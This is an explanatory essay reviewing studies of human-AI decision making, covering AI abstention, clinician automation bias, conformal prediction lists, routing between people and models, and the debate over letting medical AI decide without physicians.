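Suppose a confidence score divides the cases into two equal groups. The AI is right on 85% of the high-scoring cases and 35% of the low-scoring ones, so its overall accuracy is still 60%.

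| | AI alone | Person with advice | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 85% | 85.0% | 75% |
| Low scores | 35% | 61.5% | 75% |
| All cases | 60% | 73.2% | 75% |

If the AI advises only on the cases with high scores, the person gets 85% of those right and 75% of the rest, for a total of about 80%. This selective advice improves the person's overall accuracy, even though advice from the same AI on every case reduced it.

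The improvement depends on how well the score separates the AI's correct answers from its errors. If the score were unrelated to the errors, the AI would be right on 60% of each half, and with half the advice withheld the total would be only 74.1%. If the AI were right on 65% of one half and 55% of the other, the total would be 75.3%, barely above the baseline. The score in the example has an AUROC of 0.76, about the same as the internal scores that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models, so real scores could plausibly be good enough.

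The example conveniently assumes that the person is equally good at both halves, although people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. It also assumes that people who get no advice on a case decide it as they would if they had never had an AI.

### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the second assumption with 259 clinicians. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. An AI model scored the likelihood of each condition separately, and clinicians chose which treatments to give.

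All 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed 125 of them all its predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true diagnoses. The researchers also withheld a few right predictions, because a real filter would make mistakes too.

The table covers the decisions on which the AI was wrong, plus the few right predictions that the filter caught.

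| | Decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

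Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. During the instructions, they had to tick a box confirming that silence didn't mean this, but that may have had little influence by the sixth patient. Alternatively, the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, so experience may help. But that comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

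Developers usually evaluate abstention by simulation. They take the AI's answers where it would advise, fill in the rest with answers people gave without any AI, and calculate the overall accuracy. This experiment suggests the simulation can be too optimistic. If people in the earlier example did 7 points worse than usual on the cases without advice, overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 76.5%, and most of the gain over the baseline would disappear.

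### How people treat the advice that remains

Abstention can also affect how people respond when the AI does advise them. For example, people may take each recommendation more seriously when they have fewer to assess, as alert fatigue suggests.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but never learned whether they were right.

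The AI gave one group advice on every question, while the other group saw "No advice available" on two of the four questions from the third to the sixth. On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers measured how often people followed this advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
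| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept advice. It seemed to make others slightly less willing, but that drop was not statistically significant in the main analysis. People's actual skill on the questions did not predict how they responded to abstention.

The experts' acceptance of advice declined over time when the AI always gave it, but not among those whose AI sometimes abstained. On questions where their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 61% and then 67%. The second group also found dealing with the AI less mentally demanding, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6.

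Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to this lighter burden, but they estimate that it explains only about 2 of the 15 points. Another possible explanation is that experts grew tired of pointless suggestions. On the two questions where one group got no advice, the other group was advised to pick the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement led to lower acceptance later, but with only 115 experts across both groups, they could have missed such an effect.

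The AI abstained at random and all its advice was sound, so the experiment tests how people react to abstention, not whether abstention removes errors. Making experts more receptive is useful if the remaining advice is good, but if an adviser is often wrong and abstention filters out few of its errors, the experts, who are best at catching errors, could catch fewer of them.

### Short lists of possible answers

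Instead of staying silent when it is unsure, a system can offer several answers. The usual way to build such a list, conformal prediction, starts with a model that gives each possible answer a probability. The developer then:

1. runs the model on a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers;
2. gives each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so that a high score means a bad miss;
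3. finds the score that the desired share of cases stay at or below, with a small correction for the size of the collection;
4. includes, for each new case, every answer whose score is within that limit.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model labels a photo "bottle" with a probability of 90%, the list contains only that answer. Longer lists indicate more uncertainty, as when probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% produce a list of three.

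Conformal prediction can guarantee that a model's lists of possible answers contain the right one at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new cases resemble those in the calibration set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but it doesn't apply to each kind of case separately, so lists for hard cases might contain the right answer much less often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is also unclear how such a guarantee serves a decision maker's goals. A doctor who sees three diagnoses with a 90% guarantee still doesn't know which is most likely, or whether one is dangerous enough to treat first.

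*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal lists on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, judged the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal lists, which varied in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

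People with conformal lists were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. The lists helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the benefit came from cases where the model was confident and in effect gave ordinary advice.

Even with the lists, people did worse than the model alone on two of the tasks. On the emotion questions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people who had its lists. On the photos, people beat the model with or without the lists. The lists lowered people's accuracy on some kinds of object that the model recognised poorly.

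Participants in that experiment could choose an answer outside the list. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removed that option. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. At each step, the AI rated every burning square they could choose and allowed only those with ratings close to the highest. A single setting controlled how close the ratings had to be, from allowing every square to allowing only the top-rated one, and an algorithm searched for the best value by trying different settings on players.

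People who chose from the AI's list of moves scored about 30% higher than people without help and just over 2% higher than the AI playing alone, which is complementarity by a small margin. Players didn't have to work out when to trust the AI, because it had already ruled out the moves it rated badly. But they couldn't correct it when the best move was missing from the list. In a game, they would only lose a few points, but a doctor whose system left out the right drug would need a way to override it.

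### Opportunity, risk and the best possible combination

Routing can only help if people and the AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much those mistakes differ. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model had lied. They chose tasks that models found hard. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

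People were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on 65.3%. Combining these figures with the paper's data on disagreements gives four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because choosing the human answer there would correct an AI error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because choosing the human answer there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either side had it:

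oracle ceiling = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

No method of choosing between the two answers can beat this ceiling, because both were wrong on the other 22% of questions. Routing can improve on the more accurate of the person and the model by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 12.7 points here.

That is a big potential gain, and people contributed more to it than a second AI would have. On the questions set aside for testing, pairing people with either of two models gave a ceiling of 78% to 79%, while pairing the two models with each other gave 74.9%. The two models were more likely to make the same mistakes than a person and a model were.

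### Assistance that lowers the ceiling

Shi and colleagues also gave people help from the AI before they answered. One method showed up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the pattern of errors did:

| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
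| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | about 72.4% |

The help made people's answers more like the AI's, which left fewer errors for a router to correct. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see almost no change and miss the 5- or 6-point drop in the ceiling.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the lie-detection questions where the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate the AI preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more convincing.

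A second method used Google's Gemini to split each question into parts, fill in the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the catch rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The AI left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random. The groups may therefore have differed, and only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help. "AI wrong" refers to the model's answer when tested alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when tested alone but not when helping people. Unassisted people may have searched the web too. Still, the catch rate fell by a similar amount with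 both methods, and randomised experiments have repeatedly found that people accept much of an AI's wrong advice.

### Why routing gained nothing

A router improves on the AI only if it sends people more questions that only they would get right than questions that only the AI would get right. Suppose it sends them 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. This adds 7.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 65.3% and subtracts 4.7, for a total of about 68%. A router that sends people half of each group gets 63.9%, less than the AI alone.

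Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment to that signal, and human–AI pairing. For each, they tested several routing rules, such as taking the more confident answer or asking people whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. On average, the best rule scored 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. Even this figure overstates how well routing performs, because the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

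One reason is that the models' stated confidence and the agreement among people only weakly separate correct answers from errors. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and human agreement had an AUROC of 0.64. Adjusting the scores to match accuracy improved their calibration but did not reliably make them better at picking out errors. A router must also estimate whether the person is likely to be right, because when it correctly identifies an AI error, the unassisted human answer is right only 37% of the time.

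The comparison is also quite strict, because the researchers measured each router against whichever did better on that dataset, people or the AI. People did better on some datasets and the AI on others, so an organisation with a new kind of case wouldn't know in advance which to choose. A router that nearly matches the better one could still be useful there, because it would reduce the risk of relying on the worse one.

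A language model also read each question and assigned it to the person or the AI, using patterns from an earlier study about where people do better. This routing scored about 1 point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier patterns evidently did not carry over to the new tasks.

### When adding a person makes the AI worse

The best-known synthesis of this research, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person made results significantly worse than using the AI alone.

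This needs no special psychological explanation. With the AI right on a share *a* of cases, a person with a catch rate of *q0* and an accuracy of *q1* after right advice improves on the AI only if:

(1 − *a*) × *q0* > *a* × (1 − *q1*)

The left side is the errors the person corrects and the right side is the correct answers the person spoils. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. For someone who catches 45% of errors, the limits are:

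| AI accuracy | Share of right answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Few people could review the work of a 99% accurate system and wrongly change no more than one right answer in 200.

The experiments in the 2024 synthesis used models that are now obsolete, and as AI improves, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also described, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues instead studied a situation in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. A team should most easily do better than either alone in that situation, but the tested methods didn't consistently produce that result.

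### The case for letting the AI decide alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took this argument to its conclusion in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than either physicians or physicians with AI at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030. They are disagreeing partly with the physician Robert Wachter, who predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". (The essay's opening is on an investment firm's site, as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*)

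Some of the differences they cite are very large. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

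The essay bases its claim that doctors make AI worse on the 106 experiments and on the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it. It offers two reasons. People, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to supervise it.

The American Medical Association insists that physicians stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. That is a fair question about what patients will accept, but the answer wouldn't show whether a physician or an LLM is more accurate.

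The stronger objection is to the evidence, nearly all of which comes from written cases or simulated patients, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Some comparisons also put doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and colleagues also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 is out of date too. Newer models have probably widened the gap between AI and unaided doctors, but their effect on the gap between AI alone and doctors who use it is less clear.

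Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they selected their evidence, though it doesn't make the results they cite wrong.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that most of these studies measure steps in care, such as naming the right diagnosis, and that improving such steps has often failed to make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as a support for clinicians, so its result is as much a warning about AI-assisted care as about AI alone.

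The essay's argument is strongest against having a doctor review every case with the power to override the AI on any of them. A hospital could instead let the AI decide most cases and give doctors only the types they handle better. Emanuel and colleagues make such an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and they mention studies in which doctors matched or outperformed AI on cases with unusual features. To divide the work this way, the hospital would have to measure how doctors and the AI each perform on every type of case, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, but it wouldn't need a confidence score that detects individual errors.
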